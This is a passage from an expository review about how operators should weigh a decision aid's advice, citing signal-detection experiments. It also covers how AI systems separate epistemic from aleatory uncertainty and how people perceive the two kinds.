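Operators usually accept some of an aid's advice and reject the rest, which can be less accurate than always following the aid or never using it. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, imagine an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time alone. The user accepts half of the advice, regardless of whether it is right. After rejecting advice, the user has less time to solve the problem and is right only 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, lower than the 0.6 the user achieves alone.

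The result improves if the user can tell good advice from bad. In another of their examples, the user accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, which raises accuracy to 66%. This is better than working alone but below the 70% that the user would get by always accepting the advice. It also helps if users can predict whether they would solve a problem themselves. If these predictions are right 70% of the time and users rely on the aid only when they expect to fail, their accuracy is about 74%, better than either the user or the aid alone. Lehner and colleagues suggest that the aid could also help by flagging cases where much of the data is missing or where small changes would alter its recommendation. Such flags would mostly indicate epistemic uncertainty.

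An operator can lose accuracy by following an aid too often or too seldom, or by following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the two losses by comparing a real person with a hypothetical one who follows the AI equally often, but always in the cases where it is most likely to do better than the real person. The difference between their scores is the loss from choosing the wrong cases. Any remaining shortfall from the best possible score comes from following the AI too often or too seldom.

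### Combining the advice with one's own evidence

Signal detection theory shows how an operator with evidence of her own should choose when to rely on an aid. Each contact gives her an impression of how much it looks like a mine. Mines look more mine-like than rocks on average, but some rocks look more mine-like than some mines. Her sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. She reports a mine whenever her impression is above some cutoff. If mines and rocks are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious, the best cutoff without an aid is halfway between the two averages. With that cutoff, an operator with a d′ of about 1.35 is right 75% of the time.

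An aid changes the odds. If it is right 80% of the time on mines and rocks alike, a contact that it marks as a mine has a probability of 0.8 of being one, or odds of four to one. The operator should then report a mine unless her own impression favours a rock by more than four to one. In practice, she lowers her cutoff after a mark and raises it by the same amount when there is no mark:

best shift of the cutoff = ln[p / (1 − p)] / d′

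Here p is the probability that the aid is right, and ln is the natural logarithm. For this operator, the shift is 1.386 / 1.35, or about 1.03 standard deviations.

With these cutoffs, she agrees with the aid on 95.6% of the contacts where it is right and overrules it on 36.2% of those where it is wrong. Her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.956 + 0.2 × 0.362 = 0.837, compared with 0.80 for always following the aid and 0.75 for working alone. She overrules about one recommendation in nine and is right to do so about two thirds of the time. To rely on this aid appropriately, she should sometimes overrule it, but only when her own evidence is strong.

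For a single contact, the best cutoff is the same for aids A and B, because p is 0.8 for both. If the operator learns B's true rate, she can shift her cutoff by more or less accordingly, which raises her expected accuracy from 0.837 to about 0.861. This gain of 2.4 points is about half the five points she could gain when she had to choose between the aid and herself. An operator who already weighs the advice against her own evidence is harmed less by a bad aid, so she gains less from learning that it is bad.

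Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best sensitivity that a person and a yes/no aid can reach together. They found that a simple formula gives nearly the same values:

combined d′ ≈ √(d′ of person² + d′ of aid² − 0.3 × d′ of person × d′ of aid)

Combining a person's judgment with an aid's improves most on the better of the two when they are about equally good. A person with a d′ of 1, who is right 69% of the time alone, can reach about 74% with an equally sensitive aid. The pair can reach about 71% if the aid is right only 60% of the time, and about 85% if it is right 84% of the time, in which case the person adds almost nothing. These figures are probably too high for real work because they assume that the person and the aid have independent evidence. An operator and a program that examine the same blurred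 image will often make the same mistake.

The loss from giving the aid the wrong weight can easily exceed this benefit. Meyer and Kuchar show that with too much trust in a poor aid, the person and aid together can do worse than the person alone, and with too little trust in a very good aid, they can do worse than the aid alone. Researchers therefore measure how well people do alone, calculate how well they could do with the aid, and compare that with how well they actually do with it.

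### Participants fall short with a 93%-reliable aid

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, made this comparison in three experiments with 113 participants. Each image contained random blue and orange dots, on average 52% of one colour and 48% of the other. Participants imagined they were geologists sorting two strains of a mineral and decided which colour was more common. In some blocks of trials, an aid gave its own answer first. The experimenters truthfully told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time, and gave them feedback after every trial.

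Without the aid, participants were right about 84% of the time. With it, they were right about 90% of the time, but they would have reached 93% by copying its answers. By the formula above, someone with their unaided ability could have reached about 95% with the aid, making roughly half as many errors as they did.

Bartlett and McCarley compared this performance with the predictions of seven models of how a person and an aid might reach a joint decision. The last column of the table shows how much each model's predicted d′ exceeded the participants' actual d′, averaged over the three experiments.

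| Model | How the decision comes about | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average both strengths of evidence, with more weight on the better judge | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Average both strengths of evidence equally | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Shift the cutoff by the best amount after the aid's answer | 0.69 |
| No/no | Answer "no" only if both answers are "no" | 0.46 |
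| Best decides | Let the more sensitive of the two decide every case | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Defer to the aid at random on 93% of trials | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

Participants outperformed only the coin-flip strategy. Probability matching came closest to their actual performance, and the experimenters recommend it to designers as a rough way to predict how much an aid will help. But participants can't have been probability matching, because they deferred to the aid much less often than that strategy requires. They presumably reached a similar accuracy by choosing better occasions to defer.

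Participants' cutoffs suggest that they adjusted too little to the aid's answers. The best shift was about 1.19 standard deviations in either direction, but they shifted by 0.54 after one answer and by 0.60 after the other. These shifts would have been about right for an aid that was correct 76% to 79% of the time. The data fitted equally well with an account in which each participant deferred to the aid on a random share of disagreements, with shares scattered anywhere between none and all. The experimenters tentatively preferred the first account because it implied a consistent pattern across people. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) later tested both accounts with judgements based on numerical readings, and a mixture of the two fitted best.

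In two of the three experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. An operator could have used this to overrule the aid mainly when its evidence was weak. Participants did no better with the number than without it, and earning points for correct answers made little difference. A follow-up, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019), tested presenting the strength as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating or a verbal description, and found similar performance with all of them.

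The shortfall was larger in a more realistic task. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants used a 93%-reliable aid to look for knives in X-ray images of luggage. Their performance was closest to the coin-flip model.

### Better aids and harder tasks

Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave participants an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved performance, yet participants came closest to the best performance possible with the aid they had when it was the 60% one. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) explains that this is only because the best strategy with a very poor aid is close to ignoring it.

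An operator who always shifts her cutoff by half the best amount loses more accuracy when the aid is better. If she is right 84% of the time alone, an aid that is right 60% of the time could raise her accuracy by at most about half a percentage point, and she falls about 0.1 of a point short of that. An aid that is right 96% of the time could raise her accuracy to nearly 97%, but she falls about 1.8 points short.

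In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty, with 127 participants divided among the conditions. They calculated the best possible performance from the contingent cutoffs described above (*Online Supplement 1*). Participants fell short of it in every condition, and by the most when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. An operator should rely more on an aid when its advice is better or when a harder task weakens her own evidence. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues conclude that people underuse aids partly because they don't increase their reliance enough in these situations.

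### Whether doubt about the aid explains the disuse

Participants who are told that an aid is 93% reliable may suspect that the figure is exaggerated or comes from easier cases. Such doubt is epistemic, and it could in principle make their caution rational, but only if it lowers the reliability they expect, because only expected reliability matters for a single decision. Someone who thought the true rate was equally likely to be 90% or 96% should rely on the aid as much as someone who was sure it was 93%. To justify the cutoffs in the 2017 experiments, participants would have had to expect a reliability of about 78%, for example by thinking the true rate was equally likely to be 93% or 63%.

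That much doubt should not have lasted. Before the trials that counted, participants completed 50 practice trials with the aid, with feedback that let them work out whether it was right each time. An aid with a true rate of 93% would typically be right on about 46 of those trials. Someone who initially thought 93% and 63% equally likely should by then have favoured 93% by more than 70,000 to one. People don't keep such exact records, and a few memorable errors might influence them more than dozens of unremarkable successes. Still, a participant would have had to ignore most of the evidence to keep expecting 78%.

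In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), 160 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a simulated face-recognition system that they were told was 95% accurate. Before they used it, their median estimate of its accuracy was 95% and their mean estimate was 88%, so many accepted the figure but some doubted it strongly. Participants who gave higher estimates tended to gain more from the system, which suggests that doubt accounts for some of the disuse. But even those who said they trusted the system scored below 95%, and the average score across all participants was 91.3%.

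Participants also seemed to expect this. On average they predicted they would be right 81.5% of the time with the system's help, and 127 of the 160 predicted a score below 95%. General overconfidence can't have been the reason, because they estimated their unaided accuracy at 64% when it was 82%.

A person's confidence in a particular answer may matter more. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 participants judge each pair of faces alone before seeing the answer of a system that they knew was 92.3% accurate. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 79%, still far below the system's. The reported counts suggest that when the system was right, participants corrected a wrong first answer roughly 70% of the time if they had been guessing, but only about a quarter of the time if they had answered "definitely". They gave too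 much weight to their own certainty, since even their "definitely" answers were right only 74% of the time and they would have done better to follow the system at every level of confidence.

Psychologists have also found that people shift their cutoffs too little even when they have no aid to doubt. Meyer and Kuchar review many experiments in which this happened when signals became more common or the consequences of errors changed, a tendency known as "sluggish beta". Their review also describes people who kept responding to warnings unrelated to the state of the system. Doubt about an aid can't explain why people give worthless warnings any weight, but a general failure to adjust enough can explain both this and the disuse of good aids.

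The results for different reliabilities do not show whether doubt about the aid explains the shortfall, because participants who discounted every stated figure would also lose most with the best aid. The evidence as a whole suggests that such doubt explains some of the differences between people but probably not most of the average shortfall. A more direct test would ask each participant how reliable they think the aid is and compare their cutoff with the best one for that estimate. If the shift in cutoff was still too small, doubt about the aid's overall reliability could not be the reason.

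## How an AI system estimates the two kinds of uncertainty

An ordinary image classifier turns each sonar image into a single probability, such as a 50% chance that the contact is a mine. As with aids A and B, one figure cannot show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. To estimate that, a decision aid usually has to measure how much predictions differ among several models that fit the training data about equally well.

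### Comparing the members of an ensemble

The most direct way to get several models is to build an ensemble. Engineers train perhaps ten neural networks on the same labelled images, starting each from different random settings. Each network, or member, then receives the same new image and gives a probability that the contact is a mine.

Having many similar contacts in the training set pushes all the members towards similar answers. When there are few, the random starting settings have more influence and the answers should spread out. The aid therefore counts disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty. When the members all give a probability close to one half, the aid counts the uncertainty as aleatory, because none of them has detected a feature in the image that separates mines from rocks.

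The usual measure is entropy. For a yes/no question with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. The standard formula divides the entropy of the members' average prediction into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the members + mutual information

total uncertainty = aleatory part + epistemic part

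Mutual information is the average amount by which the entropy would fall if someone learned which member was right. It measures epistemic uncertainty, as the spread of Θ does in the variance formula.

When the average probability given by an ensemble's members is 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. If every member gives 0.5, each has an entropy of 1 bit, so the epistemic part is zero. If half of them give 0.99 and the other half 0.01, each is nearly certain and has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits are epistemic.

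| Members' probabilities | Total | Aleatory part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| Half 0.7, half 0.3 | 1 bit | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.08 | 0.92 |

With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the members disagree about whether the contact is more likely a mine or a rock, yet the formula counts only 12% of the uncertainty as epistemic. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) describes a related limitation, which is that the two parts have to share a fixed maximum. A contact that is both badly blurred and of an unfamiliar type should score high on both, but if the aleatory part is already at the 1-bit maximum, the epistemic part must be zero.

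Researchers also differ on whether epistemic uncertainty should be measured by disagreement. *Position* describes a model that has narrowed a yes/no question to two possibilities, a certain yes or a certain no. Under the entropy formula, its epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be. Other researchers count how many explanations remain plausible, and by that measure its uncertainty is close to the minimum, because only two are left. Two aids with the same evidence could therefore show an operator opposite uncertainty labels if their designers chose different definitions.

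### Dropout, Bayesian models and distance

Training ten large networks takes about ten times as much computation as training one. Dropout sampling avoids this by using a single network. The software switches off a random selection of the network's units, makes a prediction, and repeats the process, 50 times in de Jong and colleagues' experiments. It then treats the 50 predictions like those of an ensemble.

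When the output is a number, such as a price, the network can give both a mean and a variance on each pass. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of pulse signals from optical sensors, takes the average of the variances as the aleatory part and the variance of the means as the epistemic part. If half the passes give a mean of 390,000 for a house's price and half give 410,000, all with a standard deviation of 50,000, the epistemic standard deviation is 10,000 and the aleatory one is 50,000.

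A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of one fixed set. The software draws several sets of weights from it and compares the resulting predictions. Calculating the distribution exactly is impractical for large networks, so engineers approximate it. One method trains a network as usual and then centers a bell-shaped distribution on the final weights. The distribution is wider in directions where changing the weights has little effect on how well the network fits the training data.

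Distance methods measure how far the network's internal representation of a new image lies from its representations of the training images, and treat a large distance as epistemic uncertainty. They can flag an unusual image even when every member of an ensemble would agree on a prediction, but only if the network's representation captures what is unusual about the image. The aid needs a separate estimate of aleatory uncertainty.

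*Position* describes a way to combine the two. The aid first checks how far the input is from the training data, then how uncertain the classifier is, and abstains if either figure is too high. This can keep an operator from following poor advice without anyone deciding which kind of uncertainty was responsible.

### When the members agree for the wrong reason

An ensemble cannot reveal a mistake that all its members share. Tomsett and colleagues describe a classifier that has learned to distinguish types of enemy vehicle by their camouflage, although the enemy uses the same patterns on different types. Ten networks trained on the same pictures could easily all learn to rely on camouflage too. If a vehicle had a pattern that they associated with another type, they would all misclassify it with high confidence, and the aid would report little uncertainty of either kind.

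Members can also agree that a case is uncertain when the aid's explanation for the uncertainty is wrong. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a simple artificial problem that has a sonar equivalent. In the sonar version, half the contacts on sand are mines, and nothing in the images shows which half. On mud, the contacts are either all mines or all rocks. The two possibilities are equally likely, and nobody has inspected a contact there yet.

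The right probability that a contact on mud is a mine is 50%. This uncertainty is entirely epistemic, because inspecting one contact on mud would reveal whether they are all mines or all rocks, although more images from sand would not change the estimate. If engineers train an ensemble on many simulated versions of this problem, half with mines on the mud and half with rocks, every member learns that 50% is the best answer for mud. Because the members agree, the entropy formula classifies the uncertainty as aleatory.

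Young tested a noisier version of the problem with ensembles of eight small networks. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits throughout. The estimate based on disagreement among the networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to about 0.0005 bits by the end, so better training made the estimate worse.

The opposite error can occur when many solutions fit the training data. For a simple linear model, Young shows that the disagreement among ensemble members depends on the size of the random numbers used to start them. Doubling that size would quadruple the variance that the aid reports as epistemic, even though the evidence is unchanged. These results come from deliberately simple problems, and practical ensembles fall somewhere between the two extremes. The results show that disagreement can be a badly wrong estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but they do not show how often this happens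 in a working aid.

Young also argues that a single figure for epistemic uncertainty doesn't show whether to collect more of the same data or different data. The engineer responsible for the sonar software would need to know which, since more surveys of sand would not help if the uncertainty came from a lack of data on mud.

### Whether the two estimates can be separated

In an early large test, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 19 methods, mostly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They could apply the entropy formula to twelve of the methods, and for all twelve the aleatory and epistemic estimates rose and fell together. The rank correlations were between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 would mean both estimates put the photographs in the same order. Some correlation was unavoidable because ambiguous photographs were also rarer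 in the training data, but the paper estimates that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45.

Later results vary by method and task. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 for one of its models. *HybridFlow* (2025), which predicts numbers with a different kind of model, reports about 0.15 in one comparison.

De Jong and colleagues (revised February 2026) argue that the correlation between the two estimates is the wrong test of whether a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If blurred photographs are rare in the training data, accurate estimates of the two kinds must be correlated. A low correlation doesn't prove that a method has separated them, either. In one setting tested in *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), the correlation between the two estimates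 was 0.17, but the epistemic estimate had almost no correlation with the model's actual errors (0.01).

De Jong and colleagues changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. They trained models on between 1% and 100% of the available examples, which should affect only the epistemic estimate. They also replaced between 0% and 100% of the training labels at random, which should affect mainly the aleatory estimate. They then compared each estimate with the errors that these changes caused.

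With the entropy formula, each estimate generally responded to the change that should affect it, but it often responded to the other change as well. An ensemble trained on ImageNet did best. Its epistemic estimate had almost no correlation (0.015) with errors caused by random labels, but its aleatory estimate had a correlation of magnitude 0.947 with errors caused by a shortage of examples. A high aleatory estimate from this ensemble therefore did not show that more examples would be useless.

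Separation was much worse when de Jong and colleagues adapted networks already trained on ImageNet to a smaller set of photographs. Each estimate then had a correlation of at least 0.9 with errors caused by the kind of change that should affect only the other estimate. Many developers of applied systems adapt existing networks this way because they have few examples of their own. Operators also need the two estimates to be separate in individual cases, but the experiments measured averages over whole datasets, and de Jong and colleagues caution that good separation on average does not guarantee it in each case.

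The split is hard to estimate partly because a model has only limited data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that the terms of the entropy formula are only estimates of how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that they can be very inaccurate. For a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatory uncertainty and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Further tosses will remove none of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the next toss if the coin is fair, and virtually all of it if the coin has heads on both sides. The epistemic estimate of 0.28 bits is right as an average over all possible coins but wrong for both of these.

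Some recent methods give the model extra information to help separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* cites a 2026 proof that the two cannot be recovered from the final predicted probabilities alone, but argues that the proof does not apply when separate parts of a model learn the two estimates from different signals. The part that estimates aleatory uncertainty learns from how often human labellers disagreed about each example. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also uses records of disagreement, and reports a correlation of 0.785 for its aleatory estimate on one dataset that has them.

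This is probably the most promising evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated, but it requires several people to label the same examples. Their disagreement is also an imperfect measure of aleatory uncertainty. Two sonar operators might disagree about a contact because the image is ambiguous, or because only one of them has seen that type of mine before.

### Calibrating the estimates

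The estimates also depend on whether the probabilities behind them are calibrated. Holstein and colleagues note that raw uncertainty estimates often need adjustment before they are reliable. A common method, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen using cases the network was not trained on. For an overconfident network, the constant might be 2, which would change a probability of 99% to about 91%, and 1% to about 9%.

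This adjustment can change the balance between the two kinds of uncertainty. If engineers apply it to each member of the ensemble that was split between 0.99 and 0.01, the average prediction stays at 0.5 and the total uncertainty stays at 1 bit, but the epistemic part falls from 0.92 to 0.56 bits. *JUCAL* (2026) proposes calibrating the two kinds jointly.

Engineers can check a model's overall confidence by comparing it with how often the model is right, but this doesn't test whether the model has separated epistemic from aleatory uncertainty correctly. If an aid gives a 50% probability to contacts that turn out to be mines half the time, it is calibrated whether its uncertainty comes from blurred images or an unfamiliar seabed. Young makes the same point about the ensemble whose members all give 50%, which would pass every calibration test while reporting the wrong kind of uncertainty.

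Calibration on familiar cases may not carry over to unfamiliar ones either. *Position* cites experiments in which aleatory estimates became unreliable on inputs unlike the training data. This is expected, because a model that has never learned what mines look like on mud cannot have learned how often they resemble rocks there.

### Vague questions and missing facts in language models

A language model that gives advice in words has additional sources of uncertainty. One way to measure its uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and calculate the entropy across the groups. Grouping matters because differently worded answers can mean the same thing.

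Imagine asking a model each of these questions ten times and getting one answer five times and a different answer five times:

| Question | Why the answers differ | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| When did the first Harry Potter film come out? | The date depends on the country | Asking which country the user means |
| In what year did a little-known ship sink? | The model is guessing at a fact | Looking it up |
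| What is a prime number below 5? | Both 2 and 3 are correct | Nothing |

The entropy is 1 bit for all three. Asking one model repeatedly reveals only the probabilities it gives to different answers, so doing so cannot by itself show why the answers vary.

*Position*, the source of the film example, reports that an earlier study found this kind of ambiguity in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google searches. It also argues that conversation blurs the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. A chatbot's uncertainty about the country is aleatory if it has to answer at once, because nothing in the question resolves it, but epistemic if it can ask the user. The user may not know the answer, though, and too many questions may drive them away. More training data would not solve the problem, because the missing information is what this particular user wants.

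Researchers have begun to look for ambiguity directly. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) divides the uncertainty among the words and phrases of a question using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a total among contributors. A decision aid could use the result to choose what to ask the operator. In tests on two sets of language examples, with models including GPT-5.4-mini, the scores for ambiguous examples were distributed differently from those for unambiguous ones.

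*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that a signal of whether a question is ambiguous helps predict when a language model's answer will be wrong. This makes sense if a high uncertainty score sometimes reflects a vague question and sometimes a missing fact. The method needs training questions that people have labeled ambiguous or clear, and the tests covered only English text.

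Both studies concern question answering. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) observes that most research on language models' uncertainty still focuses on this, even though people increasingly use these models as agents for complex tasks. An agent that misreads a vague request at the start may base all its later steps on the mistake, and its confidence in the last step may not reveal this.

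### When the label is wrong

A decision aid might turn its estimates into a label, such as "the model lacks knowledge" or "the image is unclear", and the operator would have good reason to respond differently to each. De Jong and colleagues suggest asking a person to judge an object that is visible but unfamiliar to the model, and taking another picture of an object that is hidden. But they report that a hidden object can raise the epistemic estimate as well as the aleatory one. The aid might then refer the image to a person who cannot see any more in it than the software can.

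Software that identifies the cause of uncertainty fairly accurately can still be wrong much of the time when it names the less common cause. Suppose sonar software reports high uncertainty about 100 contacts, 20 because they are unfamiliar and 80 because their images are blurred. If it labels the cause correctly 80% of the time in both groups, it will apply the label "the model lacks knowledge" to 16 unfamiliar contacts and 16 blurred ones, so half of those labels will be wrong. An operator who relied on her own judgement for all 32 would do so for 16 blurred contacts, where she has no better view than the software and should have asked for a second sonar pass.

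The label "the image is unclear" can mislead her too, even when it is right, because, as de Jong and colleagues point out, people often have information the model lacks, like the seabed chart in the earlier example.

De Jong and colleagues conclude that separate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are "not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box" and need thorough testing in the setting where people will use them. A crew could test them on contacts that divers later inspect, by checking whether its operators are more accurate than the software on contacts labelled as uncertain because the model lacks knowledge. If they are not, the label is no reason to overrule the software.

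## How people perceive and express the two kinds

An operator forms her own impression of why a contact is hard to judge, whatever label the aid displays. She may think that someone with more knowledge could identify it, or that nobody could. Fox and Ulkumen argue that people draw this distinction without training in probability. In their account, someone judging how likely an event is attributes the uncertainty, consciously or not, to missing knowledge, chance, or both. The table applies their main contrasts to a sonar contact.

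| | The contact seems knowable (epistemic) | The contact seems random (aleatory) |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator thinks about | This contact, which is or is not a mine | Contacts like this one, some of which are mines |
| What a probability means to her | Her confidence | How often such contacts are mines |
| What she looks for | Patterns, causes and facts | Relative frequencies |
| Words she tends to use | "sure", "confident" | "chance", "probability" |

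Even young children seem to make the distinction. Fox and Ulkumen describe an experiment by Robinson and others in which children aged four to six put out trays to catch a block that would come through an orange or a green door, depending on its colour. When the experimenter had not yet drawn the block from the bag, most children put a tray under each door. When the experimenter had drawn it but kept it hidden, most put a tray under only one. The children knew equally little about the colour in both cases, as with the covered coin described earlier.

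Adults also judge single cases and classes of cases differently. In several studies that Fox and Ulkumen review, people were overconfident about individual answers to general-knowledge questions but later underestimated how many they had got right. The face-matching experiments described earlier fit this pattern.

### "80% sure" and "an 80% chance"

*Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) examines how people express the distinction in everyday language. An operator who says "I am 80% sure that this is a mine" is usually expressing epistemic uncertainty, while one who says "I think there is an 80% chance that this is a mine" is usually expressing aleatory uncertainty.

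Fox and Ulkumen summarize an earlier version of this research. Speakers gave more weight to evidence about the particular case, such as the strength of an impression, when they filled in the number in "I am __% sure", and more weight to relative frequencies when they filled it in for "there is a __% chance". Listeners likewise more often connected "sure" with reasoning about how two teams match up, and "chance" with how often each team had won in the past.

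The same operator might therefore give different numbers depending on how someone asks. If a contact looks very much like a mine but few such contacts have turned out to be mines, she might say she is "80% sure" it is a mine and also that there is "a 50% chance" it is one. A crew that wants to compare her answers with the aid's record should word the question the same way every time.

Holwerda and Newell (2021) caution in *Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty in decisions from experience* that this evidence supports a distinction in how people think only if the wording reflects or shapes their thinking.

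### Measuring which kind people perceive

Fox, Tannenbaum and Ülkümen developed a questionnaire, the Epistemic-Aleatory Rating Scale, to measure how people see a particular uncertainty. Respondents rate their agreement with up to ten statements on a scale from 1 to 7. For a basketball game, one epistemic item is that determining the winner "becomes more predictable with additional knowledge or skills", and one aleatory item is that it "has an element of randomness". The epistemic items measure how knowable the result seems, not how much the respondent knows. Someone who has never watched basketball could still think that an expert could predict the winner.

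The web appendix to *Investor Behavior Under Epistemic versus Aleatory Uncertainty* reports tests of a six-item version in nine samples. Factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings vary together, separated the three epistemic items from the three aleatory ones in every sample, although in two samples a third factor narrowly passed the usual test. The correlation between the two sets of ratings ranged from −0.30 to 0.44. If people saw knowable and random as opposite ends of one scale, it should have been strongly negative in every sample.

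*Modeling the Subjective Perception of Uncertainty*, a study with 185 participants, casts some doubt on how separate the two perceptions are. The experimenters varied the two kinds of uncertainty independently, in written scenarios and in lotteries with real money. Participants' ratings of the two kinds were still strongly correlated, and both were associated with how uncertain the choice seemed in general. Learning about the options by trying them was associated with lower ratings of both kinds, although experience cannot make a lottery less random. A new two-item questionnaire did as well as the full scale, and better in some conditions.

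These results suggest that people's answers partly reflect how unsure they feel overall. People may still perceive two kinds of uncertainty, because distinct things can be correlated, as de Jong and colleagues argued about machines' estimates. But a designer who wants to know whether operators see an aid's errors as random should be wary of relying on the aleatory items alone.

### Random outcomes that look knowable

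Holwerda and Newell showed that an option's appearance can affect which kind of uncertainty people perceive. In their first experiment, 240 students each chose between two options 110 times. One option gave close to 50 points every time, and the other gave the same on average but varied widely. Half the students saw the same two images on every trial. The other half saw images that changed slightly each time, in ways unrelated to the points.

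Students who saw changing images rated the risky option as more knowable and less random. The gap between their epistemic and aleatory ratings differed from the other group's by about 0.74 points on the seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 1.33. Holwerda and Newell suggest that in daily life differences in appearance often predict differences in outcome, as when an apple's colour is a clue to its sweetness. Sonar images also differ from one contact to the next, so an operator might suspect a pattern in an aid's errors even when nothing in the images would help her predict them.

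People who think an uncertainty is knowable have more reason to gather information, but the students' choices gave little evidence that they gathered more. Those who saw changing images chose the risky option about 6% more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, 137 students chose on each trial either to see the points or to receive them, but not both. The two groups chose to look about equally often, but many students looked only about five times in 100 trials, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

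In the first experiment, changing images made the safe option seem more random and less knowable, the opposite of their effect on the risky option. Students also gave this nearly certain option lower aleatory ratings and higher epistemic ratings overall. Holwerda and Newell therefore wonder whether items such as "The outcome is unpredictable" measure total uncertainty, which would help explain the correlation in the study of 185 people.

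### Events that seem knowable produce more extreme judgements

Suppose one player is somewhat stronger than her opponent at both chess and poker. Most people would be more confident that she will win the chess match, because luck matters less in chess. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, propose that people generally turn the same evidence into a more extreme probability, closer to 0 or 1, when an event seems more knowable. They express this as

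odds that A beats B = (strength of A / strength of B)^k

where k measures how strongly a person responds to differences in the evidence. If team A seems twice as strong as team B, a k of 1 gives odds of two to one, or a probability of 67%. A k of 2 gives four to one, or 80%.

In the first of their four main studies, 150 basketball fans estimated the chances of teams in 28 upcoming college games. Their estimates were 3.7 percentage points further from 50% for each additional point on the scale of how knowable a game seemed. In the second study, 205 people judged questions from twelve areas, including soccer, rainfall and the sizes of oceans. Answers were more extreme in areas that seemed more knowable, with a correlation of 0.91. These results are correlational, and the areas also differed in how predictable they actually were.

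The third study asked 199 people which of two American cities had been warmer, either on average over the previous year or on an arbitrary day of that year. The average k was 2.17 for the yearly question and 1.53 for the single day. If a participant rated one city twice as warm as the other, these values imply probabilities of about 82% and 74%. Participants were right to be less extreme about the single day, since temperatures vary from day to day. The study therefore shows that people respond to actual randomness, but it does not test how they respond to randomness they only imagine.

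The fourth study changed only the participants' frame of mind. A hundred students first tried to predict a sequence of Xs and Os. The experimenters told half that the sequence had a pattern to find and the other half that a computer generated it at random. All the students then estimated probabilities for the same questions about future temperatures. Those who had looked for a pattern gave probabilities that were on average 2.9 percentage points further from 50%, and their k was 1.44, compared with 0.97 for the others. This is the most direct evidence that perception affects confidence, but it is not strong. The difference in extremity was significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.035). The first task changed how random the temperatures seemed, but it did not significantly change how knowable they seemed on the combined scale.

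### When more extreme judgements are more accurate

Tannenbaum and colleagues also checked whether people who saw events as more knowable were more accurate. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. In the three studies they could score, neither the Brier score nor the proportion of correct answers was reliably related to how knowable the events seemed.

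People who saw events as more knowable were less well calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident. But their probabilities had better resolution, meaning they distinguished better between events that happened and events that did not. Someone who gives every team a 50% chance may be well calibrated, but their forecasts have no resolution. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

Which effect matters more depends on the difficulty of the question. The table gives the expected Brier scores of people who state 70% or 90% confidence in every answer.

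| Questions | Answers that are right | Score at 70% confidence | Score at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
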